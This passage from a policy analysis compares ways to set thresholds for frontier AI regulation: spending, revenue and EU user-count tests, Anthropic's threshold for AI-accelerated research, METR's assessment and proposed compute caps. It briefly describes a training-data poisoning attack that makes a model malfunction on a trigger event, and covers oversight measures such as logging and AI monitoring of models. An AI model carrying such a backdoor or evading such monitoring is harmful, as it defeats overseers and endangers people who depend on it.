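A billion dollars of spending is probably harder to hide than one training run, because it leaves invoices and payroll records that investors and tax authorities have their own reasons to check. A company could still divide its spending among several legal entities to keep each one below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with this, such as by treating businesses under common control as one. They also expect such attempts to be obvious because so few companies are near the frontier.

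But a legislature would have to decide which spending counts. Suppose a company's only research cost is $3 billion of chips that it expects to use for four years. If the law counts the whole purchase when the company pays, the company is far above the $1 billion threshold that year. If the law spreads the cost over four years, the company spends $750 million a year and never reaches the threshold. If half the chips serve customers, its research spending falls to $375 million a year. An auditor would have to separate research from other uses of the same machines, as Lifland proposed for audits of compute.

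Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need fewer changes than one based on models, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models do. Past trends suggest the difference would be small. Frontier training compute has quadrupled each year while the price of computation has fallen by about a quarter, so the cost of the largest training runs has roughly tripled a year. At that rate, spending grows tenfold in 25 months, compared with 20 months for compute.

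Revenue and spending are easier than compute to define consistently across states. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that two states with the same compute threshold could count compute differently, so one state's law could cover a model that the other's did not. The warning has become more relevant because California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

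SB 53 already partly regulates companies. It uses a model's compute to decide which developers to cover, but their safety frameworks must also cover company-wide matters such as internal governance and the security of unreleased weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this mixture could be a sensible intermediate step. Which companies to cover is not settled even in California. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists this question among the design choices the state makes as it puts the law into practice.

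The US executive branch is considering a different company-based scheme, a self-regulatory organisation for AI. According to Lawfare, its rules would have the force of law for all frontier developers, who could appeal to a supervising agency and then to federal court. The scheme would still need a threshold to define a frontier developer.

### Developers that a money test misses

Revenue is a poor measure of a new laboratory's size. Suppose a laboratory raises $3 billion from investors, spends $1.5 billion on research in its first year and sells nothing. Unless a large company controls it, California will not treat it as a large developer while it has no sales. A test based on spending would cover it that year.

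Both tests are hard to apply to state-backed and foreign developers. A government laboratory has a budget but may have no revenue, and if the state supplies chips and electricity cheaply, the laboratory's recorded spending understates what it can do. Regulators in California or Brussels may also be unable to audit its accounts. A foreign company that only publishes a model's weights online may have no local office or assets against which a regulator could enforce a fine.

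A developer can also be efficient enough to stay far below the threshold. The 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP that DeepSeek used to train R1 would have cost about $2.9 million at the 2024 price of compute. Even if DeepSeek's whole research budget had been 50 times that amount, it would have been under $150 million.

Distillation widens the gap. The student model in the earlier example cost around $700,000, including the text its teacher generated, which is less than a thousandth of the $1 billion threshold. A start-up that distils a large company's model stays below the threshold, while a large company that distils its own model stays above it because distillation has little effect on its total spending.

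Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach covers too little if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and they say they have no very good answer. They think a second set of company-based rules might work while only a few companies are following the leaders, but that strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without close international cooperation. They would spend heavily on making critical infrastructure harder to attack, partly by using frontier models. They still want company-based rules for the leaders, because new kinds of danger are likely to appear there first.

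That defence is reasonable, but it gives regulators limited time. If the cost of a given ability falls to a quarter of its previous level each year, an ability that costs $1 billion to develop now will cost about $63 million in two years. A threshold of $1 billion would cover the first companies to develop it and miss most of those that followed.

Efficiency gains weaken a spending test less at the frontier, because the leading developers tend to reinvest what they save. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to McCandlish, but a test based on the company's spending would not depend on training compute. SB 53's revenue test still does, because it applies only to developers that have passed the compute threshold. The law would not cover a company that never trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, even if it had $50 billion in revenue.

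### How EU law counts users

Reach is one of the grounds for placing a model in the EU AI Act's stricter tier. Annex XIII lists criteria that the European Commission "shall take into account" when it decides whether a model's abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Better Regulation's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) gives this wording for the period up to 1 August 2026. Two of the criteria concern users, according to the copy of the annex at artificialintelligenceact.eu. Under the first, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to it. The second is the number of registered end-users, for which the annex gives no figure.

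Reaching 10,000 business users creates only a presumption about a model's market impact, which the Commission weighs alongside the other criteria when deciding whether to put the model in the stricter tier. Training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption of systemic risk itself.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives more weight to user numbers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* explains that a platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly active users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, can be classed as "very large" and face greater scrutiny.

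The two figures are closer than they look, because a business can pass a model on to its own customers. If 10,000 businesses each built the same model into a service with 4,500 customers, and no customer used two services, the model would reach 45 million people. But the number of businesses is a poor measure of how much they use the model. A one-person shop and a bank with 100,000 staff each count once. A business that registered and never came back also counts, whereas the Digital Services Act counts only people who are active in a given month.

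Developers also can't count a model's users until they release it. A service whose users double every month grows from 1.4 million to 45 million in five months, and its developer may not have expected this when it trained the model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that a developer can hardly follow rules for handling training data if it learns only after release that they apply. But a duty to watch for misuse or report harm can sensibly begin after release.

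### Harms that grow with use

Some harms increase roughly in proportion to the number of users. If a chatbot makes one user in 10,000 harmfully dependent on it, it harms 100 people when it has a million users and 10,000 when it has 100 million. The harm from manipulation can grow faster, because people who believe something false may repeat it to others, and a model that reaches a large share of voters could affect an election.

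Heavy use also creates a single point of failure. According to the Assembly committee's September analysis, a fault in one widely used model could disrupt hospitals and finance at the same time. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of an attacker who plants malicious text in a model's training data so that the model malfunctions when a certain event occurs. The attack could do great harm across the economy even if the model was not capable enough to help anyone build a weapon. A threshold based on user numbers suits these dangers better than one based on compute or on tests of weapons knowledge.

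A biological weapon or a break-in at a power company needs only one user. More users do make it likelier that at least one of them is dangerous. If one person in ten million would use a model for such an attack, and users were a random sample of the population, the chance of having at least one attacker would be

1 − (1 − 10^−7)^n

for n users. That is about 10% with a million users and 99% with 45 million. But attackers are not a random sample. They look for the model that will help them most, so a model with 500 users could include one of them from the start, and a low user count is little reassurance.

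Inference-time scaling makes user numbers a weaker measure of this danger, because a customer who pays $10,000 for a thousand attempts at a break-in counts as one user, the same as someone who asks for a recipe. Efficiency gains and distillation are less of a problem for a user threshold, since a popular model passes it however cheaply its developer trained it.

### An internal model, an open model and a small firm

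The table applies each threshold on its own, without the compute test that SB 53 requires first. It assumes that the large company and the new laboratory each spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and that the large company has revenue above $500 million.

| Case | Revenue above $500 million | Research spending above $1 billion | 10,000 business users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large company uses a model only internally | Covered | Covered | Missed |
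| A new laboratory with no products does the same | Missed | Covered | Missed |
| A large company publishes a model's weights | Covered | Covered | Unknown |
| A small firm sells a very capable model to 300 businesses | Missed | Missed | Missed |

A model used only within the company that developed it has no customers, but it may do more work than a public one. The developer might have 3,000 employees and run a million copies of the model as agents, and a count of people would leave out the agents. SB 53's release duties also miss internal use, because the law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party and excludes access given mainly for development or evaluation. A developer can therefore use a model internally indefinitely without publishing a transparency report.

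The committee's September analysis warns that the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment. SB 53 addresses this by requiring large developers to send the state regular, confidential summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use. The July draft would have made them publish those assessments. Smaller frontier developers don't have to send any summaries. A laboratory that kept its best model for its own research, and so had nothing to sell, could remain in the lighter tier for years.

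Constantin reported that after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. If legislators applied this duty to every frontier developer, it would no longer depend on revenue.

Nobody can count the users of an open-weight model. Once someone has downloaded the weights, they can copy them or run them on their own machines without telling the developer. Download counts are a poor substitute, because a cloud company may serve a million people from one download while a thousand other downloads go unused. Annex XIII counts registered users, but people can run an open-weight model without registering, so a model used by 50,000 European businesses could have few or no registered users.

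*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests that regulators may need other ways to monitor the market for open models. They could ask cloud companies which models their customers run, or survey businesses, but both methods would miss people who use a model privately. Even a perfect count of users would come too late for some duties. Once a developer releases the weights, it can't recall them or add a filter to other people's copies, so it has to take some precautions before the model has any users. Company size is more useful for these duties because a regulator can establish it before release.

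Small firms are the hardest case. Suppose 30 people fine-tune an open-weight model to find software flaws, let it reason at length, and sell access to 300 businesses for a total of $20 million a year. Fine-tuning adds almost nothing to the model's training compute, and the firm is far below every threshold in the table. A legislature could lower the thresholds to $20 million in revenue or 300 business customers, but the law would then cover many ordinary software companies whose products could not help anyone attack a power grid.

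In the EU, the Commission could also use Annex XIII to bring such a model under its rules, because the criteria there include benchmark results, autonomy and the tools the model can use. But the Commission would first have to notice the firm, and then rely on tests despite their weaknesses. The firm might pass 10,000 business customers if its service became popular, but an attacker could open an account as soon as the service launched.

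## Can duties be tied to the speed of AI research itself?

If AI takes over more of the research that produces new models, a company's models could start improving twice as fast without a larger training run, more customers or a change in any legal deadline. Davidson describes a feedback loop in which a more capable model does more research, which leads to an even more capable model. If the loop is strong enough, progress keeps accelerating even with fixed compute, and a training-compute threshold would not detect it.

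METR has found some evidence of such an acceleration. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

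### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

In March 2025 Anthropic's policy separated two thresholds for automated AI research, one for a model that could fully automate entry-level research work and one for a dramatic acceleration in the growth of effective compute. By February 2026 Anthropic was struggling to apply the lower one. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like (Anthropic, 2026).

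Later that month, Anthropic's rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set the threshold at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could refer either to how fast models improve or to how productive researchers are. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant how fast models improve.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is that its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than about five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", for which Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". The doubling must plausibly be "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering",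 not to other factors such as more staff or compute, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The new pace must be double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three model generations. At double the pace, one year brings the progress that would normally take two. In the company's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, so it would have to grow 81-fold. If training compute still tripled, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve 27-fold instead of threefold.

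The words "or expect" let Anthropic act before the faster progress appears in finished models. They also mean that whether Anthropic has met the threshold can depend on a forecast, which is harder for outsiders to check than a test result.

### The determination of November 2026

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that leading indicators showed an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2" (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and thought it plausible that the true figure was higher (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR used the private figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

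In its review of 5 November, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models as of 15 July had crossed what it called the early-warning threshold, though Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not crossed it by then.

Anthropic changed its position over two weeks, in documents for investors considering its planned share sale. On 26 October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

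A day earlier, Anthropic had published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model's tests and risks. In it, the company wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the card assesses one model, while the determination concerns the company's progress across models. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, had already concluded on 6 November, from METR's published findings, that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

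A duty tied to this threshold could therefore have begun in July, in November or only with some future model. Nearly four months passed between 15 July and Anthropic's determination. If its models were improving at twice the old pace, they made almost eight months' worth of progress in that time.

### Surveys, code, tasks and trends

The simplest way to estimate a speed-up is to ask the researchers. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model sped up their work about twelvefold, on average. METR gave these answers little weight. In May, METR (2026) had also criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had counted one missing answer in that survey as a no. Earlier METR research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR still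 agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests.

Measures of output rely on records instead of opinions. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's software as in 2024, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. For example, an engineer whose model writes 800 lines where 100 would do appears eight times as productive by this measure.

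Controlled tasks allow a fairer comparison, because testers can give the same problem to models and to skilled people. Outsiders can run such tests on any public model. But the tests are becoming less useful as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that models usually match or beat the skilled humans METR tested on coding and optimisation. By August 2026, Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated too, and ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before. Set tasks also leave out much of a researcher's job, such as deciding which experiments to run.

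The policy's wording concerns how fast models improve, so the closest measure is the trend in their capabilities. METR measured this trend with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and included models Anthropic had not released. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that METR thought most of them fitted about equally well.

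| Evidence | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Staff polls, October 2026 | How much faster people think they work | 12 times |
| Code merged, 2026 against 2024 | Output per engineer | 8 times |
| AECI, Anthropic's models | Pace of capability gains | 1.9 times |
| AECI, all developers' models | Pace of capability gains | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | Pace of gains on well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

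METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, making the later rise look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The estimate also depends on which Anthropic models are included. Mowshowitz points out that it rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 when METR added recent internal models, and that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump instead of a lasting change of pace.

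A trend doesn't reveal its cause. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it was very unsure, and it thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Taking 80% of a doubling in proportional terms gives nearly the same answer:

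2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

Anthropic's policy requires only that a doubling of the pace be plausibly and substantially due to automation, so a speed-up of 1.7 times may be enough. It would fall short if the policy required AI alone to double the pace. The figure surprised the forecasters who calculated it. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

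### How a twelvefold gain can become a twofold one

The staff polls and the capability trend can both be roughly right, because researchers' work is only one input to progress. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days may still have to wait for chips to run it. Cotra assumes, for simplicity, that labour and experimental compute matter equally in finding better methods. If compute stays on its old course, methods then improve in proportion to the square root of the gain in labour. Better methods are in turn only one source of capability, alongside larger training runs. If both normally contribute equally, as in Anthropic's example of ninefold growth, the overall pace is

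(1 + √L) / 2

times the old one, where L is how many times faster researchers work.

| Speed-up of researchers | Speed-up of better methods | Speed-up of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

The top row shows why Anthropic had to clarify its threshold in April. A model that doubled researchers' productivity would speed up overall progress by only about a fifth. Doubling overall progress would take a ninefold gain in productivity. Cotra estimates that it would take about a tenfold gain today, because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner when they work faster.

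The match with the polls is weaker support than it looks, because it depends on an exponent that nobody has measured. If compute mattered more, so that methods improved with the cube root of labour, a twelvefold gain would raise the overall pace only 1.6-fold, and doubling the pace would take a 27-fold gain. A company can therefore use surveys as a warning that its research is speeding up, but not to establish whether it has met a threshold defined by overall progress.

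### What outsiders can check

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this information could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

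Anthropic based its November determination on what it expects from future models, and it redacted some of the material behind it, including forecasts of those models' results. Outsiders can therefore see that Anthropic declared the threshold met but can't judge whether it did so too early or too late. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

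A company's secrecy is partly in the public interest here, since publishing a faster way to do research could speed up every rival. A regulator could read the evidence in confidence, but would need the power to demand it. METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### What follows from meeting the threshold

Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to pause or slow its research. The company plans ambitious projects to defend itself against the best-resourced attackers. It also plans to keep comprehensive logs of critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It promises to check its models' alignment systematically, and to do red-teaming that finds more ways past its safeguards than its public bug bounty programme does.

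Anthropic had already launched the security projects by April 2026, and it completed its red-teaming goal for biological and chemical weapons filters in October. Williams and Freund describe the commitment at this threshold as a commitment to pursue the relevant goals in the company's safety roadmap. Anthropic can revise that roadmap and calls its contents public goals, not hard commitments.

Its recommendations for the whole industry are much stricter. A developer at this threshold should make a strong case that even a team backed by a leading state could not cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. The case should also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic declines to commit to these standards unilaterally.

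The determination may not trigger Anthropic's mandatory outside review either, because that rule applies only when a risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, and in November the company named no such model. However, Anthropic's plan for this threshold separately promises risk reports with outside review. The company told investors that it was still evaluating the implications.

### A cap on compute for capabilities research

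A rule could also limit the pace directly. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a proposal from the AI Futures Project, would cap the share of a company's compute that goes to making AI more capable. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They expect that a year would probably not be enough to prevent a disaster, and want governments to use that time to agree on more lasting rules.

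The cap depends on the other half of the proposal, regular public reports of how each company uses its compute. The company would log every job on its chips, recording who ran it, which model and data it used, and how many chip-hours it took. It would convert different chips into a common unit, such as Nvidia H100 equivalents, and estimate how much capacity stood idle. AI classifiers and human reviewers would then decide which jobs contributed to capabilities. The company would publish the resulting shares of compute, and an independent auditor would verify them.

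Larsen and Dean give the example of a company that uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% for serving customers. After a shift somewhat milder than their 15% cap would require, capabilities research falls to 19%, serving customers rises to 51%, and safety and other non-capabilities research rises from 4% to 11%. The company keeps its chips and can still earn money from them, which makes the rule easier to accept than an order to switch them off.

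The capped share includes experiments, training, data generation and the compute that AI agents use when they work on any of these. A cap would limit automated research that a training-compute threshold does not cover. But the amount of compute allowed under the cap would grow with the company's total. Going from 64% to 15% cuts capabilities compute by a factor of 4.3. If the company's total compute quadrupled each year, as the compute used in frontier training runs has, capabilities compute would return to its original level after about 13 months. Researchers might also adapt sooner, since many of the past innovations that Barnett studied took little compute.

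The hardest part is separating capabilities research from safety research. Larsen and Dean would count any work that makes models more capable as capabilities research, even if it also makes them safer, and they admit that they have no crisp definition. Their broad rule makes it harder for a company to pass off ordinary training as safety research, but useful safety work that also improves capabilities has to compete for the same 15%.

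Current figures are already hard to verify. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6% of its compute for AI research and development in one week of July. METR was due to check how the company divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment before METR reached a conclusion.

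### California's proposed limit on self-improvement

California's November review recommends giving the state the power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, which the Governor describes as a scenario in which a model can design its own successor without human input. The state has not enacted this recommendation.

The definition would probably not cover what METR found at Anthropic. People there still direct the research, and METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. If the cap applied only when no human was involved, a company could double its pace of progress several times without triggering it. The company could also stay outside the definition by having an employee approve each design, even if that person barely understood it. Lorica also asks what counts as AI-driven self-improvement.

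A workable cap would have to limit something an inspector can measure, such as the compute used by AI agents doing research. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven work used about 12% of its research and development compute in the same July week. California may soon have people to check such figures. Governor Newsom has ordered agencies to speed up work on two new laws, one setting up a framework for independent organisations to verify AI safety and the other creating a state register of AI auditors.

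### A six-week delay and a 14-day wait

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants legislation to include speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that companies need to slow AI development enough to steer it safely, but that stopping it is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

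On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced two voluntary steps towards this. Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

The AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), forecast that the 42-day training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The effect could be this small because Anthropic's staff and AI agents can continue smaller-scale research during the delay, and the January training run can use any better methods they find. The group's own proposal would cap that research too, which helps explain why it expects the cap to cause a delay of a year.

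The forecast measures only how much later dangerous capabilities arrive. Six weeks of security work could still be valuable if it prevented the theft of the model's weights.

The 14-day wait gives testers time to find problems before a new model helps to design its successor. Researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime, so they lose only the new model's advantage over it. The wait would cover about 15% of the time with a new frontier model every three months, and nearly half with one every month. But Anthropic has to decide which uses of the model count as capabilities research, the same distinction that makes a compute cap hard to audit.

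## Who should move the threshold, and how?

Anthropic can lengthen or drop its 14-day wait whenever it likes, but a threshold in a law stays the same until someone with the authority changes it. The European Commission has that authority in the EU, and the legislature kept it in California. Lawmakers could also write a formula that moves the threshold automatically.

### The European Commission's two powers

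Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 FLOP threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for instance after improvements in algorithms or hardware. The Commission does this by a delegated act, a regulation it writes under a power granted by the EU's legislators. It must consult experts from the member states, and it normally publishes a draft for four weeks of comment. Once it adopts the act, the European Parliament and the Council have three months to object, which either can extend by three more. Either can reject the act but can't rewrite it, and if neither objects, it becomes law.

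If the Commission took three to six months to gather evidence and write a draft, a new threshold would bind providers roughly 7 to 13 months after the work began. So far the delay has been in deciding to start. In April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, and Bertuzzi noted that the threshold reflected the technology of two and a half years earlier. If training efficiency improved threefold a year, the compute needed for a given ability fell about 16-fold in that time.

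The Commission had enough advice. Its research service had assembled 15 outside experts by mid-2025, and Erben and colleagues recommended regular reviews in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They admitted that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier, which is a good reason to revisit them.

It is harder to say which way the threshold should move. The growth of the largest training runs is a reason to raise it, but raising it to 10^26 would release many providers from duties that the Commission has been able to enforce only since August 2026.

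The Commission can also designate individual models below the threshold, which avoids this choice. A designation needs no scrutiny period in Parliament, so officials with good evidence could probably finish one in weeks or a few months. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months at the earliest. Designation suits one surprisingly capable model, but it would be slow for 50, because the Commission would have to justify each decision separately.

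### California's yearly advice

California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Legislators removed the Attorney General's power to change the scope by regulation, so any recommendation needs a new bill to become binding.

An ordinary California law passed in 2027 takes effect on 1 January 2028, so a change recommended in the first report could bind developers about a year later. Evidence that appeared just after that report might have to wait for the next one, which would delay the change until January 2029. But legislators can act without a recommendation, and a two-thirds majority can make a law effective immediately.

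Legislatures can also act very quickly at the end of a session. Legislators amended SB 53 on 5 September 2025, the committee heard it on 11 September, and Governor Newsom signed it that month. The committee warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions on the amendments. A legislature can therefore change a threshold faster than an agency, but companies can't predict when it will, and the public may get little chance to comment.

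Under the text of SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, the state's Government Operations Agency would have set the compute thresholds for training and fine-tuning from January 2027. The bill's original figures would have stayed in force until the agency replaced them. California's ordinary procedure for regulations includes at least 45 days of public comment and a legal review, so a change might have taken 6 to 12 months.

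This power was limited because a newly trained model also had to cost more than $100 million to be covered, and that amount could change only with inflation. If 10^26 FLOP cost $70 million in 2024 and the price fell by a quarter each year, the same computation would cost about $30 million in 2027, and $100 million would buy 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP. At those prices, the agency would not have covered any more newly trained models by lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP.

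The table gives rough estimates for each route. The last column shows how much the compute needed for a given ability would fall in the meantime if efficiency improved threefold a year.

| Route | Who decides | Time from evidence to binding change | Compute needed falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | 7 to 13 months | 1.9 to 3.3 |
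| EU designation of one model | The Commission | Weeks to about 3 months | Up to 1.3 |
| California SB 53 | The legislature and Governor | 12 to 24 months | 3 to 9 |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | A state agency | 6 to 12 months | 1.7 to 3 |

The routes also differ in what happens when politicians do nothing. Once the Commission has adopted a delegated act, it becomes law unless Parliament or the Council objects. In California, the old threshold stays in place unless the legislature acts, however strongly the department recommends a change.

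### Thresholds that move by themselves

Laws already adjust sums of money automatically. SB 1047 would have raised its dollar amounts each year in line with California's consumer price index. A relative threshold does something similar for compute. One version covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run:

T = M / 10

Suppose the threshold is set at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. If that run used 10^27 FLOP, the law covers models above 10^26 FLOP. If the largest runs keep quadrupling each year, the threshold rises to 4 × 10^26 after one year and 1.6 × 10^27 after two. A developer that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP now is therefore covered, but would not be if it trained an identical model next year.

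This keeps a regulator's workload fairly steady, at 14 to 16 new models a year in Kumar and Manning's median forecast.

Developers would need to know M, the compute used in the largest training run, which companies often keep secret. A regulator could collect the figures in confidence and publish a threshold each January for the whole year. It would also have to handle outliers. If one company trained a model with 10^28 FLOP, the threshold would jump to 10^27 FLOP, and a rival with a model at 8 × 10^26 FLOP would escape its duties although its model had not changed. Using the fifth-largest run instead of the largest would prevent this, but the regulator would then need reliable figures for at least five training runs.

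The formula also can't lower the threshold if leading developers switch to smaller runs, because M is the largest run to date. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP, and a rising threshold would miss more models like them.

The main objection to raising the threshold is that a model can fall behind the leaders and still be as dangerous as before. Suppose a model must be trained with 10^26 FLOP, exactly today's threshold, to help with a certain kind of attack. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, after two years the same ability takes only 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, while the threshold has risen to 1.6 × 10^27. A developer could then use 144 times the compute needed for that ability before the law applied.

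Supporters of relative thresholds can reply that society has time to prepare before weaker developers catch up. This argument is more convincing for some dangers than others. Software companies can use newer models to find and fix the flaws that older models exploit. But Anthropic (2026) points out in its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of proposals for governments, that disease surveillance and medical stockpiles take years to build. If nobody builds them, a model that could help make a biological weapon remains just as dangerous after better models appear.

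### An export rule tied to open models

The US government briefly adopted a different kind of relative threshold. In January 2025, the Biden administration's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion restricted exports of advanced chips and of the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. It exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the framework.

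The comparison with open models made sense for an export rule meant to keep valuable weights away from foreign rivals, because guarding a model achieves little if anyone can download a better one. The exemption could also grow whenever a developer published stronger weights, without a new regulation.

It would work badly for most other safety duties. If a company published a very dangerous model, every weaker closed model would be exempt from testing, although people might still use those models to do harm. If open models were only a few months behind, nearly all closed models would soon be exempt. The rule would also have to define "powerful" by training compute or by test results, and would have the weaknesses of whichever measure it used.

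### The dispute over 10^25 FLOP

Anthropic's framework, published in June 2026, would cover developers of models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, if those developers also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Covered developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and engage an independent evaluator, among other duties.

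Anthropic later gave some members of Congress a draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, called it a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language, in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, attacked the compute threshold the next day. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November, after Amodei called for federal legislation, Sacks argued that leading models take about 10^27 FLOP, so the threshold is a hundred times too low to single them out.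 He added that large laboratories can bear compliance costs more easily than small firms (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

Sacks would be right if compute were the only test, but the framework also has a size test that exempts start-ups. Many start-ups can afford 10^25 FLOP, which cost about $4 million in 2026 if the 2024 price fell by a quarter each year. But a start-up that spends $150 million a year on research and earns $30 million from AI would not be covered, however many models it trained above 10^25 FLOP.

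*Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案，拟将叫停前沿模型权力纳入联邦法院程序* (2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Huxiu, counts only five companies that meet both conditions: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. If the bill has the same scope as the framework, it would leave out most Silicon Valley companies.

Sacks's argument is stronger if we focus on the word "eventually." A company whose AI revenue triples each year goes from $50 million to $500 million in just over two years. By then it would no longer be a struggling start-up, but it might not be a frontier developer either. For example, Anthropic's threshold would cover a business software company that earns $600 million from AI and trains an ordinary model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, but a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would not. As training gets cheaper and AI revenue grows, more companies will be in this position.

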